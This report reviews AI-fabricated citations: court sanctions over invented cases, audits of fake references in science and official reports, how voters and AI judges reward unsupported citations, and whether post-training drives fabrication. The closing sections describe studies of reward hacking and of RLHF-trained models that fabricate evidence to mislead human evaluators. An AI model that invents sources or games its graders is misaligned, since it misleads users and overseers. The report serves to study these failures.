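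Courts have based most sanctions on rules that predate chatbots, such as Rule 11. The American Bar Association's 2024 guidance applies lawyers' existing duties to AI, but it isn't binding. The Fifth Circuit considered making lawyers certify how they had used AI and decided against it. By contrast, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* describes a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A court could read "accurately cited" as covering only the name and page number, in which case a filing that misstated a real decision's holding would still satisfy the rule.

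Courts also rely on opposing lawyers to catch errors, but this fails when both sides file unchecked work. In June 2026 Judge Sharion Aycock sanctioned four lawyers from both sides of a contract dispute in Mississippi. She fined them $8,000 in total and barred two of them from appearing in her court for two years.

In 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, issued rulings full of errors in unrelated cases because they, too, had not verified AI output, according to Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*. Rule 11 covers lawyers and people who represent themselves, so it doesn't apply to a judge's own rulings.

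### What court records reveal about the causes

The cases are good evidence of how people fail to check citations, often by leaving the job to someone or something else. LoDuca trusted Schwartz, Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had supplied were real, Feldman relied on AI reviewers, and Wilkins sent the brief back to the program that had made the errors. Each time, looking up the citations and reading the passages would have exposed the problem. But the records can't show how common these failures are, because court decisions don't record the fake cases that lawyers find and delete before filing.

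These cases are much weaker evidence about why the models fabricated anything. The court usually doesn't learn which tool the lawyer used, let alone what the lawyer typed. Lindsay never explained where her citations came from, and Gorenstein inferred that she had used AI because the only other plausible explanation was that a person had invented them deliberately. Feldman gave several accounts, and Failla disbelieved most of what he said.

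*Mata* is unusual because the court received the prompts, but they fit several explanations. ChatGPT cited no cases until Schwartz asked for some, which suggests that it invented them to comply with his request. It may also have been guessing, as Kalai and colleagues would predict, because the legal point was obscure and it may have had no real cases to draw on. The fake opinions had plausible docket numbers and the names of real judges, which could mean that training had rewarded answers that look authoritative, but a model that had only learned to imitate court decisions would produce those details too. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same request to models with different training and tell some of them that it was acceptable to find nothing.

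## How far have invented references entered science and official reports?

Invented references are still rare in the scientific literature but have become much more common since 2023. By one estimate, in August 2025 they made up 0.2 to 0.4% of the references on two large preprint servers and in biomedical journals, and 1.9% on a third server. A second large audit found a rate less than one-twentieth as high in biomedical journals, probably because it checked only references that carried an identification number.

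### Two large audits

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and from three preprint servers, where authors post work before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law).

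The check had three steps:

1. A program looked for each title in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them.
2. A language model removed references that did not look academic. The program then repaired badly extracted titles and searched again, which left 1.54% unmatched.
3. The researchers looked up the remainder in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if it had a clear match or if several papers cited a work with the same title.

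Some real works fail all three steps, so an unmatched reference isn't necessarily an invented one. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier level as the ordinary failure rate and attribute only the excess to AI. If 50 in 10,000 references were unmatched before chatbots (a hypothetical figure) and 77 are unmatched now, they would attribute 27 to AI but couldn't identify which 27.

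| Collection | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932, assuming that the trends up to August continued to the end of the year. PubMed Central accounts for almost two thirds of the August total, but Zhao and colleagues sampled only 10% of its recent papers. That sample averages about 283,000 references a month, and 0.27% of those is about 760, so the figure of 8,140 makes sense only if they scaled the sample's count up tenfold.

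Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the second audit as a letter in *The Lancet* on 7 May 2026. It covers 2,471,758 papers that PubMed Central made openly available between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), they found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of those papers.

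CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how a program checked references using the numbers that the PubMed index assigns to articles. The program fetched the article belonging to each reference's number and compared it with the details in the reference. If the two disagreed, and further filters did not explain why, the program searched for the cited work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It classed a work it found in none of them as fabricated, and a real work with the wrong number as a reference error.

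In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the figure was one paper in 458, and during the first seven weeks of 2026 it reached one in 277. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two fabricated references, but in a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. Each of the 18 matched the paper's narrow topic and was credited to real urologists. Review articles were 57% more likely to be affected than other papers, which is worrying because doctors and guideline writers rely on reviews instead of reading every study themselves.

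### Why the biomedical counts differ

Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many invented references in PubMed Central in one month as Topaz's team found in three years. Comparing similar periods narrows the gap, but much of it remains unexplained.

The *Lancet* audit covered about 66,000 papers a month. In the last quarter of 2025 it found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or roughly 340 a month. The estimate of 8,140 is 24 times as high. The next table compares the two audits and includes several figures calculated from the published totals.

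| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period compared | August 2025 | October to December 2025 |
| Papers a month | About 59,000, estimated from a 10% sample | About 66,000 |
| References per paper | 51 | 51, of which the program checked 39 |
| Invented references a month | 8,140 | About 340 |
| Share of checked references | 0.27%, or 1 in 370 | 0.013%, or 1 in 7,700 |
| What counts as invented | Unmatched titles above the level before chatbots | A work found in no database, cited with a PubMed number |

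The collections are similar in size, and the gap is too large to be due to chance in a sample with hundreds of thousands of references a month. Almost all of the gap comes from differences in the share of references that each audit classifies as invented.

The PubMed number most likely explains why the two audits differ. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed number, so the *Lancet* check included an invented reference only if a chatbot, an author or software had attached another article's number to it. The audit left out the 28.5 million references without a number, which probably include most of the invented ones. Both audits could be right if about 1% of the excluded references were invented by late 2025 (some 7,800 out of 760,000 a month). That seems plausible, but it remains a guess until someone checks those references separately.

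The *Lancet* count of 4,046 fabricated references is almost certainly too low for the literature as a whole. The researchers filtered out doubtful cases and did not measure how many fabricated references they missed. They did find that 91% of flagged references were truly fabricated, so about 360 of the 4,046 may be real works, but the audit probably left out far more fabricated references than that.

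The estimate by Zhao and colleagues could be too low, because their method can miss real titles with invented authors and invented titles that several papers have already copied. It could also be too high if real references became harder to match after 2022, for instance because authors cited more reports or very recent preprints that the databases had not yet indexed. A rise of 0.1 percentage points in the share of real references that could not be matched would account for more than a third of the estimate for PubMed Central.

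### Conference papers in computer science

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) offers a rough test of the excess method, because the researchers checked unmatched references by hand. The study covered all 17,842 papers, including workshop papers, from three computational linguistics conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. A program flagged 2,950 papers with at least one unmatched reference, and the researchers confirmed an invented reference in 295 of them. They could not show that any reference was invented in the other 90% of flagged papers.

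The confirmed cases rose from 20 papers in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP, the last of the 2025 conferences, the share was 3.7%. These are minimum figures because the program checked only references that mentioned arXiv or the field's conferences.

Unmatched references rose from 0.44% of the total in 2024 to 0.63% in 2025. With 2024 as the baseline, the excess method would give about 840 invented references for 2025. Sakai and colleagues stopped checking a paper once they had confirmed one fake, so they have no exact count to compare with this. The flagged references included at least 275 fakes, one for each confirmed paper, and at most about 800. The excess method would therefore have overestimated the number, by a factor of about three at most.

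Ordinary failures probably explain part of the overshoot. The share of papers that were flagged but had no confirmed fake reference also rose, from 14.0% to 15.5%. If the method works at least as well in biomedicine, the true monthly figure for PubMed Central is in the thousands, far above the *Lancet* count.

Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, compared the 2021 and 2025 papers of four conferences on high-performance computing. They found no nonexistent citations in 2021 and 38 in 2025, spread over 13 of 353 papers. Some of the 38 cited real papers under reworded titles, which the other audits might have accepted. They also found 46 citations in 2025 with mostly wrong authors, and none in 2021.

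The best-known cases come from NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences on machine learning. In January 2026 GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, reported more than 100 invented citations in papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025. Kyunghyun Cho, a co-author of one of the papers, publicly thanked the company, said he had checked the citations himself and posted an explanation on the conference's review site. GPTZero's count is harder to verify than the academic audits because, as Bienz and colleagues note, authors and reviewers did not have public access to its checking tool at the time.

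*GhostCite* tested chatbots, which produced invalid references at rates from under 15% to over 90%, and also audited 56,381 papers on AI and computer security from 2020 to 2025. Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, reports that the audit found invalid or fabricated citations in 1.07% of the papers, with an 80.9% jump in the final year. The study also surveyed 97 researchers, of whom 41.5% said they copied bibliographic entries without checking them.

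### What ties the rise to AI

None of these audits can prove that a chatbot wrote a particular reference. The simplest evidence that chatbots are involved is the timing. The share of unmatched references was steady in all four of Zhao and colleagues' collections until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the computing conferences went from no cases in 2021 to dozens in 2025.

The steepest rise came only in mid-2024, however, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay to journals' publication times, usually 100 to 200 days. This can't be the whole reason, because the rise came just as late on arXiv, where papers don't wait for peer review. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it came from AI search and research agents, which began to supply citations automatically. But tools that search invent fewer references than chatbots without search, so their use would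 have to have grown a lot to produce the rise. A simpler possibility is that researchers first used chatbots to polish their prose and only later asked them for sources.

Zhao and colleagues used the wording of abstracts to estimate how much AI-written text each arXiv subfield contained. Subfields with higher estimates had more invented references. The correlation was 0.44, so differences in estimated AI writing account for about a fifth of the variation in invented references between subfields. Individual papers with stronger signs of AI writing also had more invented references.

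Authors listed in unmatched references were 22.2% less likely than usual to correspond to any real researcher. Those who did had 58.3% more citations than authors listed in comparable real references. A language model that reproduces famous names most reliably would create this pattern, but a human forger might also choose famous names.

Authors rarely admit to using AI for references. All four conferences that Bienz and colleagues studied required authors to disclose any use of generative AI, but nobody disclosed using it for citations. One paper cited a real source with a link ending in a tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses, although the paper's authors had acknowledged only help with grammar.

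Paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, may also contribute to fabricated references. Topaz's team found 11 papers in one surgical journal that had the same two core authors and 15 fabricated references in total. Their subjects ranged from gene-editing diagnostics to gut bacteria. Paper mills can use chatbots too, so this explanation overlaps with AI use. The team also mentions deliberate misconduct and changes in which journals the archive includes as possible causes.

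A handful of heavily faked papers can't explain most of the increase. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with half or more unmatched rose by only 0.018 points. Paper mills could still be responsible for some of the papers with one or two fake references. Researchers whose papers had unmatched references had published much less than their peers before 2023 but had largely caught up by 2025. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to AI making inexperienced researchers more productive, but customers of a paper mill would show the same sudden increase.

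Some authors may have copied an invented reference without using AI. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, including works that don't exist. Sakai and colleagues therefore warn against treating an invented reference as proof that its author used a chatbot. In one case from the computing conferences, the only trace of a cited paper was an unfinished text with empty figures, which someone had uploaded to the networking site ResearchGate on the day submissions closed.

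### How much gets past moderators and reviewers

Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. Invented references were several times as common in these as in accepted papers, reaching 2.2% of references by August 2025. Still, an estimated 78.8% of invented references submitted to arXiv appeared on the site. Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they seem to have kept out the rest mostly by rejecting papers that were poor in other ways.

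Peer review removed even fewer invented references. The researchers checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. This figure may be somewhat high if it includes obscure but real works, which a journal would have no reason to remove.

Invented references were most common in the tenth of biomedical journals with the least scientific impact and least common in the tenth with the most. Among the journals in between, the rate ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

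Few papers are corrected afterwards. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected. Tay mentions one exception, a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted because it could not verify 25 of the 46 references. Topaz and colleagues want publishers to run automated checks before peer review and to screen papers already published.

Software can prevent many of these errors before a manuscript exists. Some academic search tools label each paper they retrieve, have a language model write an answer using the labels, and then use ordinary code to reject any label that doesn't belong to a retrieved paper. Tay checked 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, and all led to real works, though some had wrong years or titles. The test was small and informal. The safeguard would fail if invented papers entered the databases these tools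 search.

Automated title checks don't catch misrepresented sources, and the audits don't count them. Zhao and colleagues believe that such errors are more common than invented references, but they didn't measure them. A drop in invented references would therefore not show that citations had become reliable overall. Bienz and colleagues could not get ChatGPT 5 to produce a fully invented citation, so they expect such citations to disappear as models improve. However, they expect authors to keep publishing AI text that nobody has verified.

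### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026 arXiv announced penalties for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, posted them on X. As quoted by FlowingData (2026), the rules make every author fully responsible for a paper's contents, however they were produced. If there is "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a language model wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper". arXiv then bans them from submitting for a year, and afterwards accepts their work only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted it.

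Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a more flexible version of the policy to CERN Courier (2026) in July. Authors can ask for reinstatement after the one-year suspension, and arXiv will require peer-reviewed work from some of them, typically for three submissions. arXiv counts invented references as evidence, along with notes that a chatbot left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. It finds suspect papers through a detection program and reader complaints. It normally holds all co-authors responsible, but it would not suspend thousands of physicists because one member of their collaboration had posted a bad paper.

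The argument for such a strict rule is that an invented reference proves nobody looked it up, which casts doubt on the rest of the paper. Sakai and colleagues oppose immediate penalties based on invented references alone, since an author may have copied one in good faith from Google Scholar or a reference manager. They would prefer tools that let authors check their papers before submission. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcome the ban but doubt that arXiv can enforce it at scale.

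The ban also gives authors a reason to run their reference lists through a checker, which they can do without reading any of the sources. As in the courts, it is much harder to prove that someone misrepresented a real source than that they cited an invented one.

### Government reports and parliamentary evidence

There are no comparable audits of official reports, so the evidence consists of individual cases. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government on automated penalties in the welfare system. The report cited academic works that did not exist and attributed an invented quotation to a real court judgment. Deloitte later repaid part of its fee and issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed the use of a GPT-4o model.

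The same year, a commission led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. The report cited nonexistent articles and contained multiple citation errors, according to The New Republic's *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies*.

Kennedy's department faced a similar problem in court in 2026. Its new rules for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy required programmes to focus on abstinence and teach "body literacy", a loosely defined idea that includes education about fertility. An expert witness looked up seven articles the department had cited in support of body literacy and could not find five of them as described. Two appeared to be invented and three were real papers credited to the wrong journals, according to the Croatian newspaper 24sata's *Nova sramota Kennedyjeva ministarstva*.

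On 19 August Judge Christopher Cooper temporarily blocked the new rules. In his opinion, quoted by The New Republic, he called references that don't exist or don't support their claims "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but he did not find that the department had used AI. The false references were only part of his reasoning. He also found that the department had not adequately explained why it required abstinence programmes everywhere. Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Blocks Trump and RFK Effort to Get More Teens Pregnant* reports that he did not restore the 53 grants, worth about $67 million, that the department had already cancelled.

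The broadest search outside science covered submissions to Australian parliamentary committees. Journalists at *Guardian Australia* wrote a program that compared their references with academic databases, then read the submissions with the most unmatched references. Shorouk News, an Egyptian outlet, reports that the journalists found at least 39 submissions with apparently invented references, from people and organisations across the political spectrum. More than 100 submissions contained links with ChatGPT's tag. Some submitters said they did not know that AI could make up references.

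One submission to an inquiry into domestic violence and suicide attributed a nonexistent paper to Divna Haslam, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and misrepresented her team's real findings. Drilldown Reports, the company that wrote the submission, told the *Guardian* that it had used AI in its research and later found the errors, but had failed to upload the corrected file in time. It called this "human error, not AI".

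AGI's *Il Parlamento australiano è invaso da studi inventati dall'IA* (2026) reports that some of the flawed submissions ended up in committee reports. It also reports that invented references have become harder to detect. Readers could once spot one because a search for it returned nothing useful, but Google's AI summary described the nonexistent Haslam paper as if it were real. For some other invented references, both Google's summary and ChatGPT cited the parliamentary submission itself as the source.

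## Do people and AI judges prefer answers that only look well sourced?

Members of the public seem to give an answer credit for citations that don't support its claims, while trained researchers seem to mark it down for them. In one large set of public votes, irrelevant citations were associated with almost as big an advantage as supporting ones. AI judges that can't open the sources tend to favour answers that cite a wide range of them, but disagree about how many citations are too many.

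These preferences matter because developers use evaluators' verdicts to train models through preference optimisation. It is easier for a model to cite any page on the same subject as its claim than to cite one that contains the claim. If evaluators reward both equally, training on their verdicts does not encourage the model to cite pages that contain its claims.

Liu and colleagues found an inverse link between perceived usefulness and citation precision, which hinted at this problem, but they studied only four search engines. Later studies draw on thousands of votes.

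### Votes from the public

Search Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI search engines and vote for the better answer. It belongs to Chatbot Arena, which has published under the names LMSYS, LMArena and Arena. In *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues analysed the site's first seven weeks, from March to May 2025, when 11,650 people from 136 countries used it and cast 12,652 votes.

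The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts each vote from the general strength of the two AI models and the differences between their answers. A positive coefficient means that answers with more of a feature tended to win. The coefficient was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations.

They then tested whether the content of the citations mattered. For about 800 conversations, they downloaded the cited pages and had a language model label each link as supporting its claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, but there may have been too few to detect one.

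Many of the "irrelevant" citations would look fine to a casual reader. When the researchers inspected examples, they found sources only loosely related to the claim and claims that went slightly beyond what the cited page said. A voter would usually have had to open the page to notice the problem.

### What a coefficient of 0.27 means

If two models are equally strong, a coefficient translates into a chance of winning as follows:

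chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−coefficient × difference))

An answer that is one unit ahead in irrelevant citations would win about 57 of 100 votes instead of 50. A coefficient of 0.27 gives a win rate of 56.7%, and 0.29 gives 57.2%.

However, a unit here measures the relative difference in citations, not a single citation. Miroyan and colleagues followed a method from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which divides the difference between two answers' counts by the sum of those counts. Eight citations against four gives 4/12, or 0.33. A comparison of 80 against 76 gives only about 0.03, because the same difference of four is divided by a much larger total.

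The method then "normalizes" this figure, but LMSYS doesn't define that step. Normalizing usually means dividing by the standard deviation, which would make one unit a typical gap between two answers. If the step left the figure unchanged, one unit would be the largest possible gap, where only one of the answers has any irrelevant citations. Having eight irrelevant citations against the other answer's four would then raise an answer's chance of winning to only 52%.

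Similar coefficients also don't mean that voters gave similar credit for each citation. Suppose two answers each have eight supporting citations and two irrelevant ones. Adding one supporting citation to the first answer changes the figure for supporting citations by 1/17, or 0.06, while adding one irrelevant citation changes the figure for irrelevant citations by 1/5, or 0.20. Unless the normalising step cancels out this difference, the extra irrelevant citation would help the answer more.

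The estimates of 0.27 and 0.29 are also less precise than they look. If one unit is a standard deviation, 800 votes would leave a margin of error of at least 0.14 on each coefficient. Both would still be above zero, but the true coefficient for supporting citations could be noticeably higher than the one for irrelevant citations.

Even a small preference of a few percentage points, if it is consistent, can shape how a model writes, because the model learns from many thousands of comparisons in training.

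### Votes from researchers

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of voting for questions about scientific literature. Its voters were 102 graduate and doctoral students who each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and received an hour of training. Two experts judging the same answers agreed 82% of the time.

To see how citations affected the votes, they had OpenAI's o4-mini label the citations in a random sample of 3,000 comparisons. The coefficient was 0.155 for supporting citations and −0.154 for irrelevant and contradicting ones combined. The table converts the coefficients from both sites into the chance that an answer wins if it is one unit ahead and otherwise equal. This assumes that both teams scaled their units the same way.

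| One unit more of | Search Arena (public) | SciArena (researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 57% | 54% |
| Irrelevant citations | 57% | 46% (includes contradicting ones) |
| Citations of any kind | 55% | 51% |
| Length | 58% | 54% |

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 SciArena votes that had a clear winner. They controlled for which models wrote the answers, the subject, the type of question, the answers' length, and how much of each answer's content was missing from the other. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one whose citations were more varied by one standard deviation was 1.8 points more likely to win.

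The penalty for more citations applies when variety stays the same, so it falls mainly on answers that keep citing the same few papers. It doesn't show a preference for short reference lists. Hou and colleagues measure variety by entropy, which rises with the number of different sources and with how evenly an answer cites them. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2. If it cites each of them three times, it has 12 citations but still scores 2, while an answer that cites eight papers once each scores 3. Adding a new source usually raises both the citation count and the variety score, and their effects partly cancel out.

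Hou and colleagues did not check whether the citations supported the claims, so their findings neither confirm nor contradict the main SciArena result, but they do show that these researchers weren't simply impressed by a large number of citations.

They found the same pattern in ResearchQA, a much smaller collection with 169 usable comparisons judged by people with doctoral-level training. Answers there also lost about 10 points for each standard-deviation increase in mismatches between the citation numbers in the text and the reference list, which a reader can spot without opening a source.

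### Why the two groups might differ

Expertise is the most obvious explanation. The SciArena judges worked on questions close to their own fields and may have known some of the cited papers, while a Search Arena visitor might be new to the subject. But visitors wrote their own questions and knew best what they wanted. Three experts who judged 100 of the Search Arena comparisons agreed with the visitor's vote 68% of the time, excluding ties, so the votes were far from random.

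Both groups had links they could follow, so access to the sources can't be the whole explanation. But checking may have been easier in SciArena, where the evidence came from short passages and abstracts, than in Search Arena, where a link could lead to a long web page or a YouTube video. Neither analysis accounts for whether a voter opened any sources.

The type of question doesn't seem to explain why citation count mattered much less in SciArena than in Search Arena. In Search Arena, the count mattered most for questions that asked for analysis and had no significant effect on requests for practical guidance. Most SciArena questions asked for explanations, recent developments or open challenges, which are closer to analysis. If question type were the main cause, citation count should have mattered more in SciArena.

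A better explanation may be how each site produced its answers. In SciArena, both models received the same 30 passages, so neither could win by finding better evidence. In Search Arena, each product ran its own search, so a longer list of citations could reflect a better search. One Perplexity model won 63.9% of its comparisons when set to retrieve more web content and 57.6% on the medium setting. Voters may therefore have liked what the extra searching found rather than the extra links themselves.

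Length could also explain some of the effect of citation count, because a longer answer makes more claims and has more room for both supporting and irrelevant citations. But it can't explain all of it. When Arena analyzed about 7,000 of the early votes and controlled for length, citation count and the kinds of websites cited together, only length and citation count remained significant.

The design of the sites and the expertise of the voters probably both contributed, and the existing votes can't separate their effects. A better test would show the same answers to both groups of voters and randomly replace some of the supporting citations with irrelevant ones.

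### How often people look at the source

One experiment did assign citations at random, but it measured trust instead of votes. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links to relevant pages from a Google search, while others saw unrelated links taken from earlier participants' questions.

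Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers more when they had citations, even when the citations were random. Five citations raised trust no more than one did, but relevant citations raised it more than random ones.

The citations appeared as bare numbers, and participants could see a web address by moving the mouse over a number. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. About 42% of the participants who saw citations did so at least once. The share who read a source was probably lower, since hovering showed only the address.

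Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked, perhaps because they already doubted those answers or because checking raised doubts. Answers with random citations averaged 7.55 when participants had looked at a citation, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could be due to chance. Random citations therefore seem to lose their advantage once someone looks at them, but this comparison includes fewer than 200 checked answers.

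Random citations lowered trust overall, which is odd because a random "[1]" looks the same as a relevant one until someone hovers over it, and people rarely did. Either the few who checked were very disappointed, or the two groups differed by chance. Chance is a bigger concern than the published statistics suggest, because when Ding and colleagues compared zero, one and five citations, they treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person had given ten.

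The participants also had little reason to check, since nothing depended on the answers. People might take more care with a medical or legal question, but several of the lawyers sanctioned for citing invented cases had much more at stake and still didn't look the cases up. If Search Arena's voters checked as rarely as these participants, most of them couldn't tell a supporting citation from a plausible but irrelevant one.

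### AI judges that can't open the sources

Developers often use an LLM judge instead of human voters because it is cheaper. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested how well such judges predict researchers' choices on 2,000 SciArena comparisons. The best judge, OpenAI's o3, picked the same answer as the researcher 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Hou and colleagues examined which answers four openly available AI judges preferred. Each judge saw the question and both answers but could not open the cited papers. The table shows how an answer's chance of winning changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature, based on the SciArena comparisons.

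| Evaluator | More varied citations | More citations |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | +1.8 points | −3.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 points | −2.1 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 points | not significant |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 points | not significant |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 points | −12.8 points |

All four judges favoured variety more strongly than the researchers did. Skywork, the only one trained specifically to judge answers, penalised a high number of citations much more than the people did. A model trained on Skywork's verdicts might therefore cite less, while one trained on Search Arena's votes might cite more.

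Hou and colleagues also altered the reference lists in ResearchQA without changing the answers. They replaced the publication years with future or wrong past years, scrambled the words in the titles, or swapped the web addresses between references. They measured how much less often each judge chose an answer when its references had been altered.

Wrong years and scrambled titles lowered the judges' preference by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapped addresses lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two judges. This alteration is the hardest to detect without opening the links, because every title and address still looks normal.

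The judges' reactions to the wrong years don't look like careful checking either. Every judge penalised wrong past years more than future years, although a paper from the future is plainly impossible. This may be because the past years made the sources look outdated. The judges respond to some changes in a reference list, but this test can't show that the validity of the references affects their judgements.

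Hou and colleagues suggest giving AI judges access to the cited documents and clearer instructions for assessing citations. They suggest similar instructions for human judges, since even experts may take shortcuts.

### Whether these votes train AI products

Human preferences like these probably affect training. LMArena wrote in October 2024 that developers optimise most language models with an LLM judge or a reward model (a model trained to predict what people would prefer). LMArena has also claimed that "each vote has shaped real-world AI performance and development", and reports more than 300 pre-release tests of models.

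The project has an interest in making its votes sound important, and these statements don't explain how companies use the votes. A company might train a reward model on them, or it might only use a test to choose between finished versions of a product. Both would favour what voters like, but training could teach a model new habits, while a test can only choose among versions whose habits are already set.

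The Search Arena votes from spring 2025 can't have shaped the models people were voting on. Miroyan and colleagues say no company had early access to the data and the site hosted no unreleased models at the time. They then published the dataset and suggested using it to train reward models. The SciArena votes are public too, so developers could have trained later models on either dataset. Arena (2026) lists 183,043 Search Arena votes by the end of January 2026, far more than the researchers analysed.

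Whether citations caused people's votes also wouldn't matter much for training. Hou and colleagues point out that a judge can learn to rely on a feature that merely tends to accompany the preferred answer. If voters liked the products that searched more, and those products also cited more, a reward model could learn to give higher scores for the citations themselves.

OpenAI trained WebGPT, a research system from 2021, on people's comparisons of answers that cited sources, but that doesn't show how companies train their current search products. Connecting the votes to a particular product would require its developer to disclose which votes or judges it used and whether the voters or judges had checked the sources.

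## Does post-training make models fabricate more citations?

Post-trained models fabricate many more citations than their base models, largely because they cite far more often. The most detailed experiment so far did not change what training rewards, so it can't show that the reward causes the increase. A habit of doing what users ask would explain its results about as well.

### Four explanations

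A model may fabricate a citation because it doesn't know enough to write a real one. If that is the whole explanation, errors should be more common for more obscure works. The share of attempted references that are fake should also stay about the same after post-training, which probably teaches a model little about individual publications.

Kalai and colleagues add that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing more than answering "I don't know". If so, we should expect post-trained models to offer references with little basis, but fewer of them when the prompt allows for uncertainty.

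Training could also reward answers for looking scholarly, which would be a form of reward hacking. If so, fabrication should rise once training starts to use the preferences of people or AI judges, and graders who don't open the sources should prefer the resulting answers.

The simplest explanation is that a model invents sources to comply with a request it can't meet. If so, fabrication should rise sharply when a prompt asks for sources. This rise should first appear when training starts to teach the model to follow instructions, even if no grader ever rewards a fake citation. All four explanations could be true at once.

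### Human feedback and convincing mistakes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models more convincing without making them more correct. RLHF trains a language model to get high scores from a reward model.

The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, to imitate how people check code. After training, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

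| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that people judged correct, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the models improved, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

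The reading model made up evidence both before and after training, but people found it more convincing afterwards. Some of the earlier evidence was nonsensical or irrelevant. In one answer about open-access journals, the trained model produced what looked like quotations, with precise sums for the British and American economies. The judge agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as a reason. Wen and colleagues don't report how often the model fabricated evidence, so their study shows that the fabrications became more persuasive but not whether they became more common.

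Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later re-examined the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and questioned how well it represents ordinary training. They found that the code for the reading task cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500 before the model saw them. In 86 to 88% of examples, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw none of the passage. Since neither model could tell which answer was right, the model being trained could learn little except how to argue persuasively.

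Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but their results don't fully support this. In their replication of the original experiment, accuracy fell as the reward rose. When they removed the text again but kept the newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with people.

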